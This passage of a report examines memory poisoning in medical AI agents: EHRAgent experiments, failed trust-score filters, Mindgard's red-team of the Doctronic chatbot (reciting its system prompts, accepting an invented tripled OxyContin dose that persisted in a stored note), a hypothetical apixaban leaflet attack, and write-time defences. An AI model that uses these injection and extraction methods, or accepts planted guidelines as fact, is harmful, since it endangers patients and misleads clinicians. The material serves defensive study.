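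Quadrupling the number of harmless questions cut the success of the patient swap by more than half but hardly affected the drug swap. Dong and colleagues suggest that this is because MIMIC-III questions are short and worded much the same for every patient. If 40 people have asked for the first weight of 40 other patients, those questions closely resemble a question about patient 30789 and can push the planted entry out of the top four. Fewer questions closely resemble one about phenylephrine, because the drug's name makes up much of its text.

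A memory with many entries probably gives some protection against poisoning for questions that staff ask about every patient, but less for rare questions or for a drug that few patients take. Size offers little protection against an attacker who can choose the wording. In AgentPoison, the attacker's two entries ranked highest in a memory of 700.

An attacker could also target a patient admitted that morning, before anyone has asked the agent about them. If the agent saves all its work, later questions from staff may add incorrect entries instead of correct ones, because some of the answers will already follow the false link. The test in *MAFIA* prevents this by stopping the agent from saving its answers during the evaluation, which gives a cleaner measurement but leaves out one way a real memory could get worse as it grows.

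### A defence that trusted the poison

Sunil and colleagues also tried to keep poisoned entries out of memory with trust scores. The system scored each entry from 0 to 1 and saved only those with high scores. The score depended on whether the program was safe and relevant, whether its answer was correct, and whether the text contained typical signs of an attack, such as an instruction to use one patient in place of another. A saved entry's score would then decline with age, and the agent would ignore the entry once its score fell below a threshold.

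This trial used MIMIC-III and 101 attack questions. In each run, the same model served as the agent and judged its own work.

| Model | Candidate entries | Rejected | Accepted | Poisoned entries among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 151 | 69 | 82 | 54 |

With GPT-4o-mini, no candidate memory entry scored above 0.4, and the system rejected all of them, including the legitimate ones. This kept out the poisoned entries but left the agent with no memory to learn from. Only two of the 101 attack questions were recorded as blocked at this stage. Sunil and colleagues think an earlier check stopped many of the others, so the run gives little evidence of how well the scores separate good entries from bad.

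With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system accepted 82 entries, two-thirds of them poisoned, and gave every one the highest possible score, 1.0. The rejected entries all scored 0.4 or less, so moving the threshold anywhere between 0.4 and 1.0 would not have changed which entries were accepted. A simulated retrieval filter with a threshold of 0.5 also removed none of the 82.

This failure is worse than it looks because the system was helped by a score based partly on comparing the agent's answers with the dataset's known correct answers, which no hospital could provide.

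Oddly, poisoned entries passed a check against correct answers. One possible reason is that the researchers counted an entry as poisoned if its question contained the false claim, whether or not its program looked up the wrong patient. Gemini may sometimes have ignored the claim, used the right number and got the right answer. The program would then deserve a good mark, but the claim would still go into memory, where a later search could find it. The other possibility is that the check did not work as intended. Either way, the filter for suspicious wording missed 54 entries of the type it was built to catch.

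A more direct check did better in tests by Dong and colleagues. They asked GPT-4o whether each incoming question suggested that one item's data was stored under another, and it flagged 131 of 135 attack questions on MIMIC-III and 130 of 135 on eICU. However, the researchers knew exactly which attack to look for, and the same instruction caught none of the attacks on their shopping agent. When they asked GPT-4o to flag anything that might be risky, it caught 123 of the 135 attack questions on MIMIC-III but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless ones. At that rate, a clinic using the broader check would delay about two in three ordinary questions.

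## A false dose guideline saved by a medical chatbot

The tests on EHRAgent used de-identified research data. The best-documented case in a product that patients use involves Doctronic, a public medical chatbot. In January 2026, the security company Mindgard got the chatbot to accept an invented guideline that tripled the usual starting dose of OxyContin, a slow-release form of the opioid oxycodone. The dose went into a stored clinical note, and Doctronic's software added that note to the chatbot's instructions in later sessions.

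### The public chatbot and the Utah pilot

Doctronic's public chatbot answers health questions for free, and users are anonymous by default. Users can book a video visit with a licensed physician, which cost $39 when the company applied to join a pilot in Utah. Before the visit, the chatbot writes a SOAP note (a standard clinical note with subjective, objective, assessment and plan sections), and the system sends it to the physician.

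In the Utah pilot, a Doctronic AI system renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. The state agreed not to enforce some of its licensing rules against the company for 12 months. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title. The service started in December. A renewal involves these steps:

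1. The patient creates an account and proves their identity through an outside service.
2. The patient uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label, and the software reads the name, drug and dose from it.
3. The system searches Surescripts, a network that carries US prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a physician.
4. The AI asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent laboratory tests.
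5. If the renewal fits clinical guidelines, the system sends it to a pharmacy. Otherwise a physician decides.

The AI can renew only drugs on a fixed list of about 190, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a patient on a drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled drugs, a legal category that includes OxyContin. Under the signed terms, physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals before the pharmacy receives them and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. After that, they review a monthly sample of 5% to 10%.

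The agreement excludes every other service on Doctronic's website, so these safeguards do not cover the public chatbot that Mindgard tested.

### How the false dose got into the note

Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)*, published on 3 March 2026, describes an audit that began on 9 January. The testers got the chatbot to repeat its system prompts, the hidden instructions that developers place at the start of a conversation. The nine prompts, about 60 pages in total, showed that the model's knowledge ended in June 2024. The model had no knowledge of later guidelines, so the testers presented a false one as an update.

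Testers made up a regulator and a press bulletin that raised the standard starting dose of OxyContin from 10 mg to 30 mg every 12 hours. The chatbot accepted the change. A tester then posed as a patient with chronic lower back pain and asked for the standard dose and a consultation. The chatbot wrote a SOAP note recommending 30 mg every 12 hours.

A physician might be suspicious of a patient who demanded three times the normal dose, but in this note the dose appeared as the chatbot's own recommendation. Mindgard did not ask for a prescription or affect any real consultation, so the test doesn't show how a physician would have responded.

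Mindgard worries that physicians would trust the note because Doctronic advertises that its treatment plans match those of clinicians 99.2% of the time. That figure comes from a company study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which the chatbot's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases. Agreement during these visits doesn't show how the chatbot performs after someone has fed it a false guideline.

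### What lasted one session and what persisted

| Item | How long it lasted | Who could be affected |
|---|---|---|
| The invented guideline | One session | The person using that session |
| The SOAP note with the 30 mg dose | Stored after the session ended | The tester, and any physician who received the note |
| The copy of the note in the chatbot's instructions | Added again in later sessions | The tester, in later conversations |
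| Doctronic's general medical knowledge | Never changed | Nobody |

Mindgard notes that it did not alter the chatbot's knowledge base. The invented guideline disappeared when the session ended, but the dose derived from it remained in the note, which the system treated as the user's medical history. According to Mindgard, the note would still appear in the next chat even if the user deleted the original one.

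The false dose looked more trustworthy in a later session than it had in the first. It originally came from a bulletin that a user had pasted in, but now it came from a clinical note that Doctronic had written, with no sign of the bulletin. This loss of provenance makes summarised memories hard to trace, and it puts the case within ASI06.

The system added the note to the context automatically, so the false dose did not have to be retrieved by a similarity search. Mindgard shows the dose in the instructions for a later session but doesn't describe a later answer that relied on it, so its effect is unclear. An effect is plausible, since the models tested by Pulipaka and colleagues often used planted beliefs once they had retrieved them. Mindgard also doesn't report how many attempts it made, so its demonstration can't provide a success rate.

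### The replies from Doctronic and Utah

Doctronic's co-chief executive Matt Pavelle gave his fullest reply in MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot*. He said Mindgard had shown that a chatbot can produce unsafe text during a single session, which is a known property of language models. He said the text did not authorise a prescription or change how the system worked for any other user.

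He called the Utah system "structurally different" from the one Mindgard tested. The Utah system gets the patient's medicines from their records, checks doses against outside clinical databases and sends unusual cases to a physician. He said a user might persuade the chatbot to promise a forbidden drug, but the chatbot cannot change the code that enforces the drug list. If the limits work this way, they are a strong defence, because a false note can influence what a language model writes but not the rules in a separate program.

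Pavelle also told Axios in *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* that, outside Utah, a licensed physician reviews every prescription before authorising it. He said all Doctronic programmes exclude controlled drugs "regardless of what appears in a conversation or generated note".

Utah's AI office told MedCity News that it had known about this type of risk before the pilot began. In a status update on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, about three months after launch, the office acknowledged that the testing had found potential vulnerabilities but concluded that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the office, and a physician was still approving every renewal.

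| Mindgard's claim | Reply | How far it answers the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A user can make the chatbot recommend a false dose | This is a known weakness, confined to one session | Doctronic accepts the result and disputes its importance |
| The renewal system might have the same weakness | It is a different system that can only renew existing prescriptions | Fully, if the system works as described |
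| A physician could receive a false note | Physicians review prescriptions, and controlled drugs are excluded | Fully for an OxyContin prescription; for other drugs, the physician must notice the error |
| The note remains and enters later sessions | Controlled drugs are excluded whatever a note contains | Only for prescriptions of controlled drugs |

Nobody at Doctronic or the AI office directly addressed the stored note in these replies. "Single session" is accurate for the invented guideline, but Mindgard separately claimed that the note outlasted the session. Pavelle came closest to an answer with a remark to Axios about a "generated note", which settles whether the false note could lead Doctronic to prescribe OxyContin. The remark doesn't cover whether the system keeps such notes, for how long, or whether a user can correct them.

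The evidence that the Utah system is separate comes from Doctronic and the state. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told MedCity News that his company could neither prove nor disprove that another version of the chatbot existed. Doctronic and the state are in a position to know, but neither cited a test of the same attack on the renewal system. The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026), an opinion piece, calls the difference between the systems reassuring but not conclusive. That is fair, although the signed agreement confirms the most important limits on what the pilot may prescribe.

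### What an attack on another patient would need

Mindgard changed only its own record, and no prescription resulted. Mindgard also sells security testing, so it benefits when a finding looks alarming. But Doctronic did not deny that its chatbot produced the false dose. The dispute is mostly about what could happen as a result.

Pavelle played down the risk that people would try to get the wrong doses of permitted drugs, because he doubts there is a large black market for statins. That makes sense if the attacker is a patient who wants drugs. But someone who wants to harm a patient doesn't need a black market, and the pilot's list includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause serious bleeding at too high a dose.

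Suppose someone alters a leaflet about apixaban so that it gives twice the correct dose. A patient uploads the leaflet to the public chatbot, asks about a bruise and requests a consultation. The chatbot writes the false dose into her note. A month later she asks how much to take, and the chatbot relies on the note. She already has tablets at home, so she could take too much without a new prescription.

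Several parts of this example go beyond what Mindgard showed. Its tester typed the false guideline into the chat after manipulating the chatbot into reciting its instructions. An outsider would need a document with the same effect, or access to the patient's account or device. Mindgard suggests that someone could prepare a conversation for another member of their household, but it did not test this or an uploaded document. The chatbot also writes the note only when the patient requests a consultation, and the physician who reads it could correct the dose.

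The Utah system would probably stop the false apixaban dose. The pill bottle and the Surescripts record would both show the real dose, and the AI is not allowed to change it. But a renewal also depends on information these checks don't cover. If a stored note falsely recorded a normal kidney test, the dose on the bottle would still match. It is unclear whether this could happen, because the agreement does not specify whether the renewal system can read notes from the public chatbot. A patient could also give the system the same false information directly.

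A successful attack of this kind would affect only one patient's record. To reach many patients, an attacker would have to alter something those patients share, such as the guidelines that Doctronic's physicians write for its AI. Mindgard did not report a way to do that.

### Changes to the chatbot and the pilot

Mindgard sent Doctronic its findings on 23 January, and a support employee passed them to an internal team. Two days later, Mindgard received an automated message that the request was closed. Mindgard replied that the problem remained and that it planned to publish its findings, and Doctronic's support system closed the request again. When Axios published its article in March, the researchers said the flaws persisted. Doctronic's replies at that time did not describe a fix, and it is unclear whether the company has since changed how the chatbot stores notes.

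The pilot has changed more visibly, mostly in response to clinical concerns. On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for its immediate suspension. The board argued that every renewal requires a clinical reassessment, and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Its letter did not mention Mindgard. The next day, the Utah Department of Commerce refused to suspend the pilot because a physician was still reviewing every renewal (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

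In a May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the AI office examined whether to require access to the patient's existing health record. The State of Utah's slides for the board list stronger record requirements and outside validation of the company's data among the pilot's improvements. Access to another clinic's record would help against false notes because the system could compare them with a separate source.

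ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that, in early results from the pilot, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The state's slides report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. The reviewing physicians work for Doctronic, which is one reason the outside validation matters. These figures describe how the system handles renewal requests in practice, not how well it would resist a deliberate attack.

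By late October, the AI office's *Frequently Asked Questions* listed two further changes. Each medication group must now reach 250 prescriptions before it can leave the pilot's first phase. Previously, the whole pilot could leave after 250 in total. The office also removed butalbital, a headache drug, and flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, from the list. According to the same page, the pilot's term was October 2025 to October 2026, and the office would decide whether to continue it. The page listed no decision to continue, so it is unclear whether the pilot was still running in December.

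Utah has meanwhile extended the approach to other companies. *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes three new clinical pilots that the state announced on 5 October. One, run by August AI, renews prescriptions under limits similar to Doctronic's. Another allows Nolla Health's AI to prescribe only pre-approved topical medicines for mild to moderate acne. A mistake with these should do less harm than a wrong dose of a blood thinner, but Nolla's system can't compare a first prescription with an earlier one, the check that would catch a false dose in a renewal.

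## Whether people catch a wrong record in time

A false entry harms a patient only if nobody stops the decision that rests on it. In the earlier example, a clinic's agent stored a false note about metformin and kidney tests, which affected 120 decisions. That estimate left out the chance that a clinician notices the mistake. If c is that chance, the number of mistaken decisions that reach patients is

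120 × (1 − c)

Out of 120 mistakes, a clinic that catches 90% lets 12 through, and one that catches 30% lets 84 through. The share caught, c, depends largely on who sees the agent's output before it takes effect.

| Arrangement | Last point at which the error could be seen | What this check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician reviews the output | When she signs the note or approves the order | Facts that she doesn't compare with the chart or ask the patient about |
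| The agent acts within set limits | When software compares the action with its rules and the prescription record, or when a pharmacist fills the prescription | False facts that no rule covers, such as an invented normal kidney test |
| A patient follows the advice alone | When she reads the advice, before she takes the tablet | Doses and rules that she has no reason to know |

### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

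NEJM Clinician describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians worked on six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). About 70% did so. The group shown suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors scored significantly lower for diagnostic reasoning than the group shown error-free suggestions. According to its protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial studied automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions.

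All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, which did not remove the effect. The course may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

Warnings have shown some benefit. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, who assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light with an accuracy rating for each case. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be small.

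The traffic light might not help people catch a false record. It showed the average rating from three other language models, which presumably rated each recommendation against the case as written. If the record contained an invented penicillin allergy, advice to avoid penicillin would look correct and the light could be green.

An AI's explanations do not reliably protect people from its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

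Citations can make people more likely to accept a wrong answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions alone and again after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 decisions, however, the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

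This comparison was not randomised, because the physicians themselves judged whether a citation gave support, and one who was already persuaded may have been more likely to say it did. The comparison is still relevant to poisoned documents, because an agent that has retrieved a false guideline can cite it accurately. A physician who opens the citation would find text that supports the wrong dose.

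Reviewing messages to patients is closer to everyday clinic work. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 did not adequately address the errors. Yet 75% considered the drafts safe. If clinicians missed the metformin mistake as often as these physicians failed to correct errors, 78 to 90 of the 120 decisions would go uncorrected. This comparison is rough because the simulation was small and concerned different mistakes.

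Experience helps people catch errors, but not reliably. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The researchers first gave ten correct suggestions, which built trust, and then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

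In another trial, when the AI was wrong and the reader had been right, readers switched to the AI's diagnosis at least 31% of the time. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians gave up a correct answer in 17 of 48 such cases, or 35%. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the randomised crossover trial with the 31% rate, recorded only 12 of these switches in 5,264 AI-assisted readings, or 0.2%. That figure is low partly because the AI was wrong in only 120 readings. In 81 of these, the reader had made the same mistake without help, so at most 39 of the readers' diagnoses were correct to begin with.

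Doctors may also rely on AI less in ordinary practice than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real consultations, compared notes by doctors who had received a chatbot's report with notes by doctors who had not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, which suggests that doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. The comparison did not test whether doctors would have noticed a false statement in a report.

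### What reviewers have to find in AI-written notes

AI scribes are programs that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of regulators' documents, reports that official guidance treats the clinician's check of the draft as the main safeguard, but that the documents differ on what the check should detect. Any error the clinician misses becomes part of the chart.

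*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-month pilot at a Californian health system in 2024. Physicians rated 356 of the 7,545 notes drafted by the AI scribe and scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if uncorrected. In the table, serious errors are those scored 4 or 5.

| Type of error | Notes affected | Notes with a serious error of this type |
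|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 (2.0%) |
| Invention | 41 (11.5%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| Real information wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person | 33 (9.3%) | 5 (1.4%) |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 (0.6%) |

Omissions were more common than inventions but less often serious. About 22% of the notes with an invention had a serious one, compared with 11% of those with an omission. The serious errors included a false statement that a patient had diabetes and a wrong dose in the treatment plan. One mild error was leaving out a food supplement.

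Nineteen notes (5.3%) contained at least one serious error. At that rate, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts would have had one. Physicians made no changes to 14.9% of the 960 notes with editing data. If they were as likely to leave a seriously wrong draft unchanged as any other, about 60 drafts would have entered the record with serious errors uncorrected. The true number could be lower, because physicians may leave a note unchanged because it is correct. It could also be higher, because a physician can correct a spelling mistake and miss a false diagnosis in the same note.

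The physicians who had seen the patients gave the ratings, usually within hours. They were well placed to spot an invented diagnosis but may have overlooked things they had forgotten. The tool dates from 2024, so a current scribe may have a different error rate.

Lists of medicines can produce a different mix of errors. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a video-enabled scribe on simulated medication histories. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong (2%). Of these, 36 were incorrect entries and 10 were omissions. Eight of the errors concerned a drug's name and eight concerned its strength or form. In one case, the scribe recorded a prawn allergy as "no known allergies".

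An AI scribe can also record someone else's mistake. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, two scribes were tested on simulated consultations containing 20 interpreter errors, and they carried 55% and 60% of the errors into their notes. For errors in translating what the patient said, the rates were 80% and 100%. In one case, the interpreter left out a patient's remark that she had trouble hearing. A physician who doesn't speak the patient's language would have little chance of noticing that omission.

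Summaries of existing charts look somewhat better. In *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025), two clinicians judged 97 of 104 AI summaries of hospital records accurate. That score does not separate omissions from inventions, or minor errors from dangerous ones. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* used simulated primary care records, and reviewers found 11 inaccuracies in the AI's summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. They labelled only one of the 11 an invention, a claim that the metformin dose was raised because diabetes control was worsening. The patient had simply tolerated the lower dose, and the repeat blood test had not yet been done.

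Error rates vary between studies partly because reviewers judge notes differently. *CARE* (2026), which proposes a safety check for medical summaries, measured how far pairs of clinicians agreed on which sentences were invented. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the pairs scored between 0.44 and 0.80. When a hospital compares two products by their published error rates, some of the difference may therefore come from the reviewers.

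### Copied errors in charts

False statements persisted in health records long before AI scribes, because clinicians copy text from earlier notes. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, studied daily notes from one US intensive care unit. Between 2017 and 2022, the copied share of notes by residents (physicians in training) rose from 42% to 56%.

One reviewer then checked the copied text in 173 of the 2022 notes against medication records, laboratory results and signed orders, and found 521 errors in 149 notes, or 86% of those checked. Omissions made up 61% of the errors, statements that contradicted the record 28%, and outdated statements 11%. One note described an improved measurement and a plan to stop dobutamine, a drug that supports the heart, but by then the measurement had worsened and the patient was back on the drug.

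Outdated statements were somewhat more common when patients had stayed longer and when notes contained more copied text. The study did not rate how dangerous the errors were. It also did not check the text that residents typed themselves, so it can't show how many errors they would have made without copying.

An AI agent's memory can preserve errors much as copied text in a health record does. A statement stays in place after the facts change, and its copies can look like confirmation. Clinicians interviewed for *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record* admitted they sometimes forgot to update copied text, especially when they were busy. An agent that keeps an old dose in memory makes a similar mistake, but with no person there to remember the update.

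Copying still gives people more chances to notice a wrong record than an agent's memory does. A clinician has to select the text and paste it into a note that others can read, whereas an agent can retrieve an entry and use it without showing it to anyone. Copied text also keeps its wording, while many memory systems reword what they store. The Epic record software used in the study logs whether each character in a note was typed, copied or inserted by a template, so the reviewer could highlight exactly the copied parts. Many agent memories have no comparable log.

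A copied error usually stays in one patient's chart, unless someone pastes it into another patient's, but a false rule in an agent's shared memory can affect every patient it seems to apply to. An agent that summarises a chart containing copied mistakes can also pick up errors that came from neither an attacker nor a model.

### Whether language models notice false clinical text

In February 2026, Omar, Sorin and colleagues published a large test in The Lancet Digital Health of whether models question false statements in medical records. They took real discharge summaries from the MIMIC database and inserted one false recommendation into each, according to HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026). One was that a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus should drink cold milk.

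The researchers also used social media discussions and 300 simulated cases that physicians had checked. According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, they tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts, and recorded whether each model accepted the false claim. (The announcement by the lead researchers' institution, Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, gives smaller totals of nine models and more than a million prompts.)

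Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the models accepted false statements in discharge notes more often than those in social media text. The style of a hospital note may make a model more likely to accept a claim. But the notes and the social media discussions seem to have contained different false claims, so differences in plausibility may explain some of the gap.

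Omar and colleagues presented each claim in a neutral form and with ten kinds of faulty argument. Most of these arguments made the models less likely to accept the claim, according to HealthManagement's *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation*, but in the pooled results an appeal to authority made them more likely to accept it. Larger models tended to accept fewer false claims, with exceptions.

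These tests did not involve agent memory, but some memory entries, such as the SOAP note in the Doctronic test, resemble the hospital notes that misled the models.

A second opinion from another model helps only if that model works from independent information. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 published cases, presented together with a clinician's reasoning. Expert reasoning made all 21 more likely to include the correct diagnosis, while misleading reasoning made 14 significantly less likely to include it. A second model that reads the same false note could therefore repeat the first model's mistake.

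### Agents that act within set limits

If an agent is allowed to act without approval for each case, the last reliable check may be a program that the model cannot change, such as the dose comparison in the Utah pilot. Such a check works only for facts that someone has written a rule for, and only if the record itself is right.

Physicians in the pilot's final phase review a monthly sample of 5% to 10% of renewals. If five renewals in a month are based on false notes, a random 5% sample has a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample has a 41% chance. If the reviewing physician recognises the error only half the time, the chances of catching at least one fall to 12% and 23%. Sampling will therefore usually miss an error that affects a few renewals, though it can reveal one that affects hundreds.

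The pharmacist may be the last person to see the prescription before the patient does. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised crossover trial of one part of a pharmacist's work. Thirty pharmacists compared photos of filled bottles with a reference image, 100 times with AI help and 100 times without. For half of them, the AI also displayed how certain it was.

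Without help, the pharmacists rejected 81.2% of the wrongly filled bottles. When the AI wrongly approved a bottle, pharmacists who saw no certainty rating rejected it 76.7% of the time, and those who saw one rejected it 83.3% of the time. Lester and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty protected against bad advice. However, each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, so the difference is between 23 and 25 out of 30 decisions, which is very weak evidence.

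There is more data on false alarms, where the AI wrongly rejected a correct bottle, because each pharmacist saw 16 of them. Pharmacists accepted the bottle 81.2% of the time without a certainty rating and 86.2% with one, compared with 94.6% when they worked without AI.

This check would not catch a wrong dose already in the prescription. If an agent's false memory led to a prescription for 10 mg instead of 5 mg, a bottle of 10 mg tablets would match it. Pharmacists also look for unsuitable doses and interactions, but 10 mg may be a normal dose for someone else. They could recognise the error only if they had correct information about this patient where the agent's memory was wrong.

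### Patients who follow advice alone

When a patient at home asks an assistant whether to take another tablet, she may be the only person who sees the answer. She knows some things better than any clinician, such as whether she has ever reacted to penicillin. Grattan and colleagues cite research in which up to 25% of patients found errors in their records. If the assistant showed her its record of her allergies before using it, she would have a good chance of correcting any errors.

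A patient is much less able to catch a wrong medical rule. *What's Going On With Me* examined hospital discharge letters that GPT-4 had rewritten for patients. Of 860 sentences, 31 (3.6%) were medically wrong. GPT-4 had also added information from outside the original letter in 24.1% of the sentences, so a patient could not have checked all of them by comparing the two letters. GPT-4 is an old model, and the study did not test whether patients noticed the errors.

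A patient's own beliefs can also make the assistant less accurate. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, simulated patients described their symptoms in a biased way, and diagnostic accuracy fell markedly in all six models. An error in the assistant's memory could also change what the patient believes. If an assistant repeatedly and wrongly tells a patient that she is allergic to penicillin, she may start to say so herself, and her next doctor would hear it from the person who should know best.

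### The search for documented patient harm

Nobody appears to have published a case of patient harm that investigators traced to poisoned or corrupted agent memory. The Doctronic test comes closest among deployed products, but it changed only the testers' own record and led to no prescription.

The absence of such reports is weak evidence of safety because the cause of any harm would be hard to find. If a clinician catches a false allergy, she may correct it without reporting anything. If she misses it, the result looks like an ordinary prescribing decision she signed. An investigator may blame the model, or may find that the memory entry has since been rewritten or deleted. Grattan and colleagues note that documentation errors have figured in settled malpractice cases, but a chart usually still contains the disputed text years later.

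The lack of published cases proves little about whether false memories have harmed patients. Suppose that they had harmed 100 patients, and that each case had a 1% chance of being traced to its cause and published. The chance of finding no published case would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If each case had a 10% chance, it would be less than one in 30,000. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real chance of tracing a case. Still, the lack of reports makes frequent and obvious harm less likely, because an agent that kept recommending dangerous doses to many patients would probably attract attention.

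## Checking data before the agent stores it

Clinicians often miss a wrong dose or an invented diagnosis in a finished draft, so it helps to stop the false entry earlier. A write-time check tests an item before it enters memory. If an entry fails, later sessions never retrieve it and the agent can't copy it.

The check can use the proposed entry, its source (if the system recorded one) and the existing contents of memory. It cannot use the question that will bring the entry into the context, because nobody has asked it yet.

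A check can fail by storing a false entry or by rejecting a true one. Rejecting everything would stop every attack, but it would also keep the agent from learning that a doctor had changed a dose. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this as a control in *MemPoison*, a benchmark that shares its name with the attack by Wang, Chen and Yang. With all new entries rejected, agents answered only 2.2% of the questions that depended on a genuine update.

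| Check | What goes in | What the system tests | What comes out | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text scan | The wording of the entry | Whether it resembles a command or contains secrets | Store, edit or block | False statements in ordinary language |
| Trust score | The entry, its source and sometimes existing memory | Whether scores for usefulness and risk meet a threshold | Store or reject | False entries that look useful or come from a trusted source |
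| Provenance record | Source, author and date | Whether the fields are complete and the source exists | Store with a label, or hold | False statements from a real source |
| Write permission | The writer's identity and the field to change | Whether this writer may change this field | Store or refuse | Mistakes by permitted writers |
| Confirmation | The proposed entry, shown to a person | Whether the person agrees | Store, correct or discard | Errors that the person overlooks or can't judge |
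| Holding area for the agent's own output | The agent's answers and summaries | Whether a separate source supports them | Move to trusted memory, or keep apart | Errors that the other source shares |

### Scanning for instruction-like text

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested how much the wording of an attack affects a scanner's results. They wrote two versions of each malicious message. In one example, the first version orders the agent to copy an outsider into all correspondence about a client. The second introduces the outsider as a new colleague in charge of records and politely asks the reader to include her.

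When asked to look for prompt injection, GPT-5.4-mini flagged 85% of the commanding messages but only 6% of the polite ones. DataFilter, a model trained to detect such attacks, flagged no messages of either kind. The false policies in Ahad and colleagues' study also got past two safety classifiers at every checkpoint.

A plausible false fact is even harder to detect, because it may contain no request. "The usual starting dose is 10 mg" and "The usual starting dose is 30 mg" differ by one character, and both could appear in a genuine guideline. To tell which is false, a program needs the correct dose, which it can get from a system of record, meaning the authoritative database for a fact.

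### OWASP Agent Memory Guard

OWASP offers a free program called Agent Memory Guard as its reference implementation for ASI06. It sits between an agent and its memory and screens every read and write. According to OWASP's *Agent Memory Guard*, the documentation for version 0.2.2, its detectors look for:

- wording typical of injected instructions;
- passwords, access tokens and personal data;
- changes to protected fields;
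- unusually large entries, and fields that change unusually fast.

The operator writes a policy that assigns an action to each finding. The program can allow the entry, remove the sensitive part, quarantine the entry or block it. In the documentation's example, the program allows a note about a planning discussion, removes an access token from a second entry and blocks a third that tries to replace the agent's goal.

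Some fields, such as a user's identity number, should never change. For these, the program keeps a SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint computed from the content. If someone bypasses the agent and edits the field directly, the field no longer matches its hash. This check can't detect a value that was already wrong when the program computed the hash.

The example policy allows anything that no detector flags. A note giving a starting dose of 30 mg would pass because it contains no command or secret and is a normal size. A clinic could put its dosing rules in a protected field, but the policy would then block correct changes as well as false ones.

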